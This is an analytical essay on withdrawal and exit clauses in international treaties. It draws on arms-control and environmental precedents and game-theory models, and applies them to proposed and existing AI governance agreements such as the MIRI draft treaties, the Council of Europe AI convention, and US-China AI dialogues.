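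Copying from earlier treaties may explain some of the exceptions. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) covers 619 environmental agreements signed between 1994 and 2014. About 34 per cent required exactly twelve months' notice of withdrawal, just over a quarter required less, about 2 per cent required more, and 36 per cent gave no notice period. States were more likely to sign an agreement if they had already signed others with the same notice period, perhaps because the same officials advise on successive treaties and prefer terms they know. The supreme-interests clause spread from the 1963 test ban to later treaties in much the same way.

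Fixed end dates are more common than the three treaties compared here suggest. In a random sample of agreements, *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) found that the typical agreement had a finite duration, as did more than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Drafters are evidently willing to specify when a treaty will end, but they usually do so by setting a date or a fixed term.

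### Why states leave international organisations

For *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) searched news reports and archives for exits from 534 organisations since 1914. They included only treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The NPT has no secretariat, so North Korea's departure from it is not counted. They found 488 exits, and in about a fifth of these the other members had suspended the state. States withdrew 387 times up to 2022, or three to four times a year, and the rate has not risen recently.

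States were more likely to leave if their policy preferences had drifted away from those of the other members, or if they were losing power relative to those members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain both results by treating withdrawal as a bargaining move. A state that disagrees with most members cannot win a vote, so it threatens to leave. If its power is declining, it has reason to make that threat now, while the other members still need it.

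By one estimate, states carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw from treaties, and about half of those that leave eventually return. In 2018 the United States announced that it was leaving the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and took back the announcement before the waiting period ended. North Korea's notice of 1993, which led to talks with Washington, looks similar. Bargaining explains less well why Finland and other states left the landmine convention. They wanted the option of using mines, and no change to the convention short of lifting the ban would have satisfied them.

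Nationalist or populist governments were not systematically more likely to leave, and states did not leave organisations with strong enforcement more often than those with weak enforcement. The second finding is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to add inspections to the BWC, but states that object to strict enforcement may never join such organisations, so the data would not count them as leaving.

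Most organisations outlive a withdrawal. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubted that there was a general link between withdrawal and an organisation's death. The risk does rise when a founding member leaves. This fits the collapse of the Washington Naval Treaty after Japan gave notice better than it fits the NPT's survival after North Korea did.

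### Do exit clauses cause exits?

Negotiators choose an exit clause with the risk of exit in mind, so treaties that are easy to leave and treaties that are hard to leave differ from the start. Comparing the two groups would therefore not isolate the effect of the clause.

In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) studied 2,536 investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. They coded how long each treaty would remain in force if one side gave notice the day after ratifying it. On the same measure, the Paris Agreement would bind a state for about four years and the NPT for three months. When the country exporting capital was a democracy, treaties tended to bind both sides for longer if the other country was less democratic. Huikuri and Shim argue that democracies want an easy exit for themselves but give it up when they do not trust the partner to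 protect investors.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose negotiators conclude 100 treaties with trusted partners and 100 with doubtful ones. If exit were easy, 5 of the trusted partners and 20 of the doubtful ones would leave. A strict clause would cut the doubtful partners' exits to 10, so the negotiators use one with them and give the trusted partners an easy exit. The researcher then finds 10 exits under strict clauses and 5 under easy ones, and could conclude that strict clauses drive states out, although they prevented 10 exits.

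The opposite error can also occur if governments demand an easy exit from the treaties they most expect to regret. Easy exit clauses will then seem to cause departures that would have happened anyway. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a country's system of government, but they have no data on a negotiator's private doubts about a partner.

There is also less independent evidence than the number of exits suggests. Countries ended 176 investment treaties unilaterally between 1995 and 2021, but 75 of these exits came from a single change of policy in India, and Ecuador and Indonesia accounted for another 25 and 21.

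Some of the best evidence comes from organisations whose treaties had no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the 1950s. All four came back within a few years and accepted that they had only stopped taking part. According to Helfer, such states often paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. The lack of an exit clause did not keep them participating, but it may have made returning easier, since legally they had never left. These are only a few cases, and no longer attending an organisation's meetings is very different from leaving a ban on weapons.

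The evidence that clauses affect the timing of exits is much better. South Africa announced in September 2012 that it would not renew its investment treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, but the treaty ran until March 2013. The United States gave notice under the Paris Agreement on the first day the lock-in allowed. A study could check many treaties to see whether notices bunched just after lock-ins expired, which would show that the lock-ins had delayed exits. If fewer states left in total, the delay had probably given some of them time to change their minds.

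### More members or firmer promises

Helfer describes a trade-off for treaty drafters. An easy exit makes a treaty safer to join, so more states may join or accept stricter duties. But once the treaty is in force, an easy exit also lets members leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, which gives the others less reason to rely on the treaty.

An exit clause can make a state willing to join a treaty it would otherwise reject. Suppose a state expects to gain 2 from a treaty in normal conditions and to lose 10 in bad conditions, which have a one-in-five chance. Without an exit clause, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so the state does not join. If the state could leave early enough to limit the loss to 1, the treaty would be worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, and the state would join.

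Now suppose its partner has to spend 3 to comply, perhaps by closing a factory, and will get back 4 only if the treaty lasts. If the treaty has an 80 per cent chance of lasting, the partner can expect to gain 0.2. If an easier exit lowers that chance to 70 per cent, the partner can expect to lose 0.2, so it keeps the factory open. The exit clause has then brought in a member but reduced the cooperation the treaty was meant to produce.

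If a treaty is very hard to leave, a state may cheat instead. Helfer expects widespread violations if the exit clause is too narrow and compliance proves more burdensome than expected.

Peacock and colleagues found that states were more likely to sign environmental agreements with longer notice periods, which seems to conflict with the idea that an easy exit attracts members. The two may be compatible, because a state wants an easy exit for itself and a hard one for everyone else, but a treaty normally has to give them all the same terms. Where the main fear is that others will leave and enjoy the benefits for free, a long notice period may reassure more governments than it deters. However, only 2 per cent of the 619 agreements, or about a dozen, have notice periods above twelve months, so the result for those periods rests on very few treaties, which may have been attractive for other reasons.

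### Escape clauses: staying in but pausing a duty

An escape clause lets a state suspend a particular duty for a time without leaving the treaty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models its use in trade agreements. Governments promise low tariffs but cannot predict domestic pressure for protection. If imports suddenly rise, a government may value protection enough to break the agreement. An escape clause allows it to raise the tariff, accept a penalty such as compensating its partners, and later return to the promised rate.

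The penalty for using the clause must be large enough to deter routine use but small enough that a government will accept it in a crisis. Suppose a government gains 1 by raising tariffs in an ordinary year and 5 in a crisis. With a penalty of 0.5, it would use the clause every year. With a penalty of 6, it would never use the clause and might break the agreement in a crisis instead. Any penalty between 1 and 5 restricts the clause to crises. Accepting the penalty also shows the partners that the government values the agreement enough to want to stay.

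Like an escape clause, the supreme-interests clause is meant for emergencies, but it sets no penalty for using it. The model also assumes that the state can resume its duty afterwards, which is reasonable for a tariff. But a state that used a two-year pause from its NPT duties to build a bomb would still know how to build one when it came back. Escape clauses are therefore better suited to duties that states can easily resume, such as filing reports, than to bans on dangerous technology.

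The typical agreement in Koremenos's sample had a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, so a government under temporary pressure often has to choose between leaving the agreement and breaking its rules.

### How a treaty's duration affects who joins

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) studies treaties that limit emissions but let each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. A country that invests heavily can later cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it for deeper cuts when the treaty comes up for renewal. Countries that foresee this invest less as the end of the treaty approaches. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because a partner can take advantage of an investment once a country has made it.

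A long treaty postpones the next negotiation, so countries invest more. Every country would like the others to sign a long treaty while it stays outside and benefits from their cuts. In the model, the others can respond by signing only a short treaty and waiting for that country to join. They invest and achieve less under a short treaty, which also hurts the country outside. If that loss is big enough, the country joins from the start and everyone signs a long treaty.

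The result depends on the treaty not fixing how much each country invests. If it did, a short treaty would no longer discourage investment, so the other countries would have no useful threat and most countries would stay outside. Leaving investment out of the treaty can therefore attract more members.

The model assumes that members stay for the agreed term. If any of them could leave a twenty-year treaty on one year's notice, the long term would protect their investments less, because a member could force a new negotiation by threatening to leave. The threat of a short treaty also has to be believable. States without nuclear weapons could make such a threat over the NPT until 1995, but many of them wanted the treaty to last for the sake of their own security.

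### Barrett's self-enforcing treaty

There is no world government to force a state to remain in a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many states would stay if each did what was best for itself.

Suppose ten identical states can each cut their pollution at a cost of 1. Each cut is worth 0.3 to every state, including the one that makes it. A state acting alone would lose 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so it does nothing. If all ten make the cut, each gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.

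Suppose some of the states form a treaty and do whatever is best for the members together. Three members would not cut, because each would gain 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1 by doing so. Four members would cut, because each would gain 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. The table shows what happens if one member then leaves.

| Members of the treaty | Gain to each member | Gain to a state that leaves | What the remaining members do |
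|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | Stop cutting |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Continue |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Continue |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | Continue |

With four members, a state that left would lose its net gain of 0.2, because the other three would stop cutting. With five, the other four would continue, so a state that left would save its own cost of 1, lose only the 0.3 from its own cut, and be 0.7 better off. The same is true at every larger size, so members keep leaving until four remain. No outsider wants to join them, since it already gets 1.2 without cutting and would get 0.5 as the fifth member.

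A member therefore has a reason to stay only when its exit would bring the treaty down. The members of a larger treaty could threaten to stop cutting if anyone left, but the threat would not be credible. If one state left a treaty of ten, the other nine would each still gain 1.7, which they would lose by carrying out the threat.

Drafters could try to make the threat automatic with a clause that ended the treaty if membership fell below ten. A state that left would then get 0 instead of 2.7, which would give all ten a reason to stay. The clause works only if a replacement treaty would be slow or difficult to negotiate, because the other nine would want to sign one immediately, and a state thinking of leaving would know that.

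The four-member treaty achieves much less than full cooperation would. Its members gain 0.8 between them and the six outsiders gain 7.2, a total of 8 out of a possible 20. In this model, the stable treaty has fewer members when the possible gains are larger. If each cut were worth only 0.15 to every state, the treaty would have seven members and achieve 3.5 out of a possible 5. If each cut were worth 0.6, it would have two members and achieve 10 out of a possible 50.

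A notice period barely changes these results. If the states played the same game every year, a state that left the ten-member treaty would be 0.7 better off in each year after its exit. One year's notice would delay that gain but not remove it. Notice helps for reasons the model omits, such as an election during the waiting period or the chance for other states to prepare.

### Testing the model's assumptions

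The example leaves out penalties and reputation. Leaving a treaty with five or more members is worth 0.7 to a state, so any penalty above that, such as a loss of trade, would keep all ten states in. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with states outside it, and no state has left. Damage to a state's reputation could have the same effect as a trade penalty. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that withdrawal makes a state look like a less reliable partner to other governments and to markets, but this damage has not been enough to stop every exit. A trade penalty works only if the remaining members are willing to impose it, since it usually hurts them too.

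Suppose two of the ten identical states merge into one large state, with twice the costs and benefits and a cut twice as big, and it forms a treaty with three small states. A small member would raise its gain from 0.5 to 1.2 by leaving, because the others would keep making their cuts. If the large state left, the three small ones would stop, and its gain would fall from 1 to 0. By this reasoning, the largest member has the least incentive to leave. Yet the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The other members stayed, which was easy because each sets its own target.

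Barrett's model assumes that states' interests don't change. In a treaty between two states, either one's exit ends the treaty, so the model predicts that neither will leave. Yet the United States ended its missile treaties with Russia in 2002 and 2019, probably because it no longer thought the limits were worth keeping. Suppose each state's cut is worth 0.6 to both states, and the burden of making a cut rises from 1 to 1.3 for one of them. That state now gains 1.2 from the two cuts and loses 1.3 by making its own, which leaves it 0.1 worse off than with no treaty, so the prospect of the treaty's collapse doesn't deter it from leaving. The model explains why states leave to benefit from other members' efforts, but many arms-control exits have had a different cause.

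The model also assumes that every member is tempted to leave and let the others do the work. Most of the NPT's parties don't want nuclear weapons, so they give up almost nothing by staying. A state that does want them has to consider whether its neighbours would follow it out. Even if the treaty survived, the state could lose the restraint it valued most, that of its neighbours, and end up less safe than before.

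Experiments suggest that people are less willing than the model's states to let others benefit without contributing. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), small groups decided whether to set up a body that would make its members contribute to a common fund. Players could stay outside and still share in the benefits. In theory, some would have set it up without the rest, as in Barrett's four-member treaty, but players often refused to create a body that let anyone benefit without contributing. Most of the bodies they did create included the whole group.

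Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984), in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, tested whether the most cooperative members of a group leave when given the option. Their subjects could leave a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but all do better if nobody cheats than if everyone does. Cooperative players did not leave more readily than the others. Both experiments involved individuals playing for small sums, whereas a government has to answer to voters and allies and may be giving up a weapon. The results are therefore better evidence against the model's assumptions about human motives than a forecast of what states will do.

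## Exit clauses in draft AI agreements

In Barrett's model, a state stays in a treaty if it would lose more than it would gain by leaving. Two draft AI treaties from 2025 would impose such a loss. A state would have to give up most of its AI chips before leaving, and the remaining parties could use force if it later tried to build a forbidden system. No government has adopted either draft. The AI agreements that governments have made are much easier to leave, and most are voluntary.

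### The 2023 draft: the old clause again

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations performed by a computer) to develop.

The exit clause in Article XIII closely follows the NPT's. It uses the same supreme-interests wording and requires a statement of reasons, but the notice period is six months instead of three. The leaving state would notify the United Nations Secretary-General, as depositary, rather than the Security Council.

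Miotti's draft adds no duties for a state that leaves, so it has the NPT's main weakness. A party could build large data centres for permitted work, give notice, and use the same machines for a banned system six months later.

The draft would let an international agency lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that the agency could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in most or all domains. But the parties would only promise to negotiate the creation of this agency. Article II separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence with no such condition, so lifting the cap would leave this more important ban in place.

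### Article XV: giving up chips before leaving

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty published with the book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes with a warning that its authors are "not well-versed in international law".

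In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published their own draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that would bring superintelligence closer.

The book treaty's *Article XV* and its counterpart in the MIRI agreement are almost identical. Both have unlimited duration and keep the supreme-interests ground, and both add the following terms:

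- The leaving state gives twelve months' notice to the technical body that runs the inspections.
- During that year it helps the inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves.
- Under supervision, it sends its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad to approved control, or permanently disables them.
- After it has left, other parties may still take "Protective Actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

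Article XII of both drafts defines Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, parties are supposed to first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

Both drafts leave out the NPT's requirement that a state explain which events made it leave. An explanation could help other parties see whether they can still resolve the complaint.

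The table also includes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (2024), the only one of the four texts that governments negotiated as a binding treaty. "None added" again means the exit clause creates no duties beyond the ordinary ones.

| Text | Ground for leaving | Notice period | Duties during notice | Residual duties | What ends the agreement |
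|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | Supreme interests, with reasons | 6 months | None added | None added | No ending clause; an agency may lift the cap |
| Book treaty, 2025 | Supreme interests, no reasons required | 12 months | Help with certification; remove or disable chips and chip-making equipment | None stated, but exposure to Protective Actions | No ending clause; unlimited duration |
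| MIRI agreement, 2025 | As in the book treaty | 12 months | As in the book treaty, with the United States and China also supervising | As in the book treaty | No ending clause; unlimited duration |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | None needed | 3 to 4 months | None added | None added | No ending clause |

### Which weaknesses the new terms address

The twelve-month notice period gives inspectors time to work. Three months would have been far too short to check North Korea's nuclear programme. A year is more realistic for AI chips because inspectors should already know where the chips are. The book treaty gives each party 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find its large clusters and move them to declared sites.

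Removing chips is meant to lengthen breakout time. The drafts cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 10,000 of them would take less than three days. A state that left with its data centres intact could therefore exceed the cap in its first week outside the treaty, whereas a state with only small clusters would need years, unless it secretly combined them.

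A state that gave up its chips would also struggle to replace them after withdrawing, because the book treaty presumes that parties will refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties. This restriction resembles the trade penalty in the Montreal Protocol. The treaty also tries to limit what a state could gain from membership before leaving. When a party wants to buy chip-making equipment, the treaty's agency has to consider the risk that the party will withdraw.

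Protective Actions respond to the Security Council's failure to act against North Korea in 2003. Under Article XII, any party could act without a vote, and the agreement's governing council would review the action. Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, which imposed Security Council sanctions on North Korea, as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. It is a poor precedent for action by individual parties, because the resolution bound North Korea as a continuing member of the United Nations, while Protective Actions would rest on the treaty the state had left.

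None of these terms deals well with the knowledge a state would keep after leaving. It would still have its researchers, and the treaty's ban on research would no longer bind them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. Even a small group might find algorithms that need much less computing power. Inspectors could therefore correctly certify on the day of exit that a state was unable to build dangerous AI, and the state could still gain that ability a few years later.

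### How the two drafts differ

The agreements differ most in who supervises an exit. The book treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and most decisions need only a majority. In the MIRI agreement, the council at first consists of the United States and China and acts by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

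This creates a problem if one of those two states leaves. If China gave notice, for example, its chips would have to go to a place the council approves, but Article XV does not suspend China's vote during the notice year, so China could reject every destination. It would then have to disable the chips. If it refused to do that too, the council could not find it in violation without China's consent. The United States could still take Protective Actions alone, but doing so against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous.

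Smaller states have a different reason to worry about the MIRI agreement. Its council can amend it for all parties, whereas any party to the book treaty can block an amendment. If the United States and China agreed on a new duty that France had not accepted, France would have to comply or leave, and it would lose its chips if it left.

### Would a state accept these terms?

Governments might refuse to join an agreement that made them give up so much to leave. They would lose much more than the banned systems, because the same chips run the ordinary AI services that both drafts permit. Losing chip-making equipment would be even worse. The book treaty defines advanced chips broadly enough to include many of those in phones and cars. Read literally, Article XV would require South Korea to give up much of its chip industry before it could leave.

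The drafts' exit terms are defensible in that they would apply equally to every party, and a government may care more about keeping its rival in than about being able to leave. According to Huikuri and Shim, democracies accepted stricter exit terms in investment treaties when they distrusted the other government. If the United States and China both believed that a race to superintelligence would kill everyone, each would want the other's exit to be as hard as possible. But a government that thought the danger was small would have little reason to accept the terms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

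The terms would also be hardest on a state with a good reason to leave. Suppose a party discovers that its rival is secretly training a banned system. If it withdraws, it has to give up its chips, while the rival may keep the hidden ones. It could instead stay and use the agreement's other remedies. The accused state has five days to explain itself, the council can order an inspection, and the injured state can take Protective Actions. If these failed, the injured state would probably claim a right to suspend its duties because of a material breach, as the United States did with the INF Treaty in 2019. Suspension would let it keep its chips, so a very strict exit clause might lead states to suspend their duties rather than withdraw.

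A state could also give notice and refuse to hand anything over. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and suggest three stronger measures that their draft leaves out:

- The United States and China could build "killswitches" into each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.
- New chips could need regular approval from several states to keep running, and would stop if those states withheld it from a country that left.
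- States could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

The approval system looks the most promising of the three, because the chips would stop without anyone attacking them or entering the country. But all three would give foreign governments power over a state's AI systems even while that state was complying. A government could threaten to use a killswitch in a dispute over trade or territory, and hackers might find a way to trigger it.

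### Force against a state that has left

States are generally free to refuse to sell chips to a country or to deny visas to its officials. Military force is much harder to justify. The UN Charter forbids it except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

Both drafts claim that self-defence may include pre-emptive action, because superintelligence could threaten every state very quickly. This is a very broad reading of the law. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first to stop an imminent attack, but training an AI system is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, saying that it had to prevent a future nuclear threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the UN Charter.

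One reply is that a former party agreed to this when it joined, since under Article XV Protective Actions could continue after exit. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent, as it gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. But that right applies to members, and a government can normally withdraw its consent to foreign forces on its territory. It is also doubtful that a treaty can waive the ban on aggression in advance, because that ban is widely regarded as a peremptory norm. The argument from consent fails for states that never joined, against which the drafts authorise the same actions.

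Scher and colleagues also argue that states will act to protect themselves whether or not a treaty allows it, so it is better for the treaty to set limits. Under their draft, an attacking state must explain its purpose publicly, stop once the threat has gone and annex no territory. They cite the 2010 cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. These show that governments use force in this way, but not that it is legal. The 2025 strikes also gave Iranian politicians a reason to call for leaving the NPT.

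The threshold for force is also low. The book treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. A former party could therefore face military action for training a model similar to one that a company built before the treaty existed.

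The Security Council could lawfully authorise force against a small state, but not against the United States or China, since either could veto it.

### Is this still a right to withdraw?

A state could probably leave lawfully under Article XV, subject to its conditions. Treaties can attach conditions to leaving, and the landmine convention keeps a state that withdraws during a war bound until the war ends. A state that completed the Article XV process would no longer have to report its training runs, admit inspectors or enforce the research ban. The article does not forbid it to build superintelligence afterwards, but the state would lose the equipment to do so before leaving, and the article includes a warning that other states may respond.

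In practice, a state that left the institutions would still be subject to the ban. Scher and colleagues write that states that leave "forgo the right to AI infrastructure" in the eyes of the parties. They accept this because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, in which case letting states escape the ban would defeat the agreement.

The draft agreement could have left out the exit clause. Under the general law of treaties, a state might then have argued that the nature of the agreement implied a right to withdraw on twelve months' notice. If that argument had succeeded, the state could have left with no duty to give up its chips. The clause at least sets out what an orderly exit would involve.

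### A pause that starts only when the risk is too high

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a more limited agreement. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend strict oversight of AI development above a computing threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits and could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable.

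States would have less reason to leave this treaty in ordinary times, because they could keep developing AI. They would be tempted to leave when the institutes ordered a pause, especially the state whose companies were ahead. If that state could leave on three months' notice, it might give notice, wait and then resume development. A conditional treaty therefore needs a long notice period too, ideally one longer than most pauses.

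### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how powerful AI systems may become and does not apply to national defence.

Article 35 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI lets a party denounce the convention at any time by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three full months have passed. The wait is short and the party need not give reasons, but the convention doesn't forbid any weapon that a state would become free to build by leaving. The clause is therefore a poor model for a treaty that limits dangerous AI.

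The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement with companies, not a treaty, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI in general. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, use outside auditors and give a board committee oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the one-page document is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

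The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contains no end date and no procedure for leaving. A voluntary promise hardly needs an exit procedure, since a company can stop keeping it without notice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor, so outsiders might not learn that a company had stopped. The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its measures into law. If Congress did so, the companies could no longer leave at will.

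The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in late September 2026, after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted statements set no limits on AI development and include no exit terms.

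On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. The incident channel still needed practical rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on which ones to pass on.

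Either government could abandon the channel without saying so, by no longer reporting incidents. Its reason might have nothing to do with AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the dialogue was part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, so a new trade dispute could end the dialogue.

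## Choosing a notice period, exit duties and ending conditions for an AI agreement

So far the United States and China have only agreed to talk about AI. If they negotiated limits, they would have to decide how much warning a departing state must give, what it must do before leaving, and what would end the limits for everyone. Finke's paper surveying older treaties, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, also proposes some answers.

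### Finke's assumptions and criteria

Finke assumes the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. The states outside the agreement are much weaker in AI but could still develop an advanced system. The members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect it to make their economies grow much faster. Members cannot shut down one another's chips, so a state that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation.

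A relaxation condition is a stated condition for raising the cap, and a large enough increase would in effect end the agreement. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the parties should be able to meet the condition only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** the parties should be able to agree on whether they have met it.
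- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about AI should have a plausible way out.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties should have used something similar with success.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He reasons that states expecting both great danger and great benefits from AI will care most about relaxing the cap at the right time. He then rates seven options.

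| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
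| Leaving the conditions to a later decision | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one author's judgement, which he does not test. His text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, but his table rates it as medium.

The result depends heavily on how much each criterion counts. In this illustration, low scores 1 point, medium 2 and high 3. If the criteria count equally, a fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, followed by progress in preparedness with 8. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times and verifiability twice, preparedness leads with 23 points to the fixed limit's 19.

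Finke recommends deciding the conditions for relaxing the agreement later, which is the only option he could not rate for accuracy. His agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Any party could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

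### The case for four months' notice

Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has bought enough chips to train a system at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. A member that sees this wants to leave in time to stay ahead. According to the figures Finke cites, the fastest large data centre so far took about 4 months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one, which would use roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, would take 12 months.

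To see how the notice period affects this race, suppose the member gives notice on the day the outsider starts building, already has a data centre, and cannot start training until its notice ends. Suppose also that a training run takes either state 3 months. An outsider that builds in 4 months has its system at month 7. If the notice period is N months, the member has its system at month N + 3.

| Notice period | Outsider builds in 4 months | Outsider builds in 12 months |
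|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Both finish at month 7 | Member finishes 8 months earlier |
| 12 months | Member finishes 8 months later | Both finish at month 15 |

Both states need the three months of training, so it makes no difference. The member keeps up only if its notice period is no longer than the outsider's building time. Finke chose the faster building time, so his four months is the longest notice period that keeps the member from falling behind in the worst case he considers. An eight-month delay would be serious, since he estimates the American lead over China at about seven months.

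The calculation assumes that the member learns of the construction at once. If the member takes two months to find out, a four-month notice period leaves it two months behind a fast builder.

A short notice period is a poor answer to this danger, however. It lets the worried member race, but the others, still bound by the cap, will probably give notice too. If the members believe the system itself is the danger, a second state building one makes them less safe. The members could instead include a clause for raising the cap together when an outsider comes close to it. The naval powers did something similar in 1938, when they raised their limit on battleships because Japan was outside their treaty.

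The members would also have some power to stop the outsider from getting that far. In a post on states that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI points out that American companies design most AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, and one Dutch company makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. If China, the United States and their allies controlled exports together, an outsider could hardly make advanced chips of its own. It would have to buy or smuggle enough chips to reach the cap, and tighter export controls might prevent that more cheaply than a race.

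Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop advanced AI. He cites the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty, an odd example because any one of its five parties could end it for all of them, and Japan did.

### How much warning the other members need

The members that stay want a long notice period because they need time to respond to the one that leaves. Their warning time is the notice period plus the leaver's breakout time.

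Suppose the remaining members need 12 months to investigate, agree on sanctions and strengthen their defences. If the leaver keeps its data centres, its breakout time is the 3 months that a training run takes. A notice period of 4 months would then give the others 7 months in total, 5 fewer than they need, while a notice period of 12 months would give them 15.

If the leaver has to give up its chips first, as both 2025 draft treaties require, the notice period matters much less. Suppose the leaver needs two years to replace the chips and then three months to train. Even with four months' notice, the others would have 31 months before it finished training. Chip removal therefore gives them far more time than an extra eight months of notice would, although inspectors would need much of a year to supervise it. The drawback, which those drafts share, is that the same chips run ordinary AI services.

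Scher and colleagues consider a harsher version, in which all countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI. Their proposal relies instead on inspections and the members' willingness to enforce the rules.

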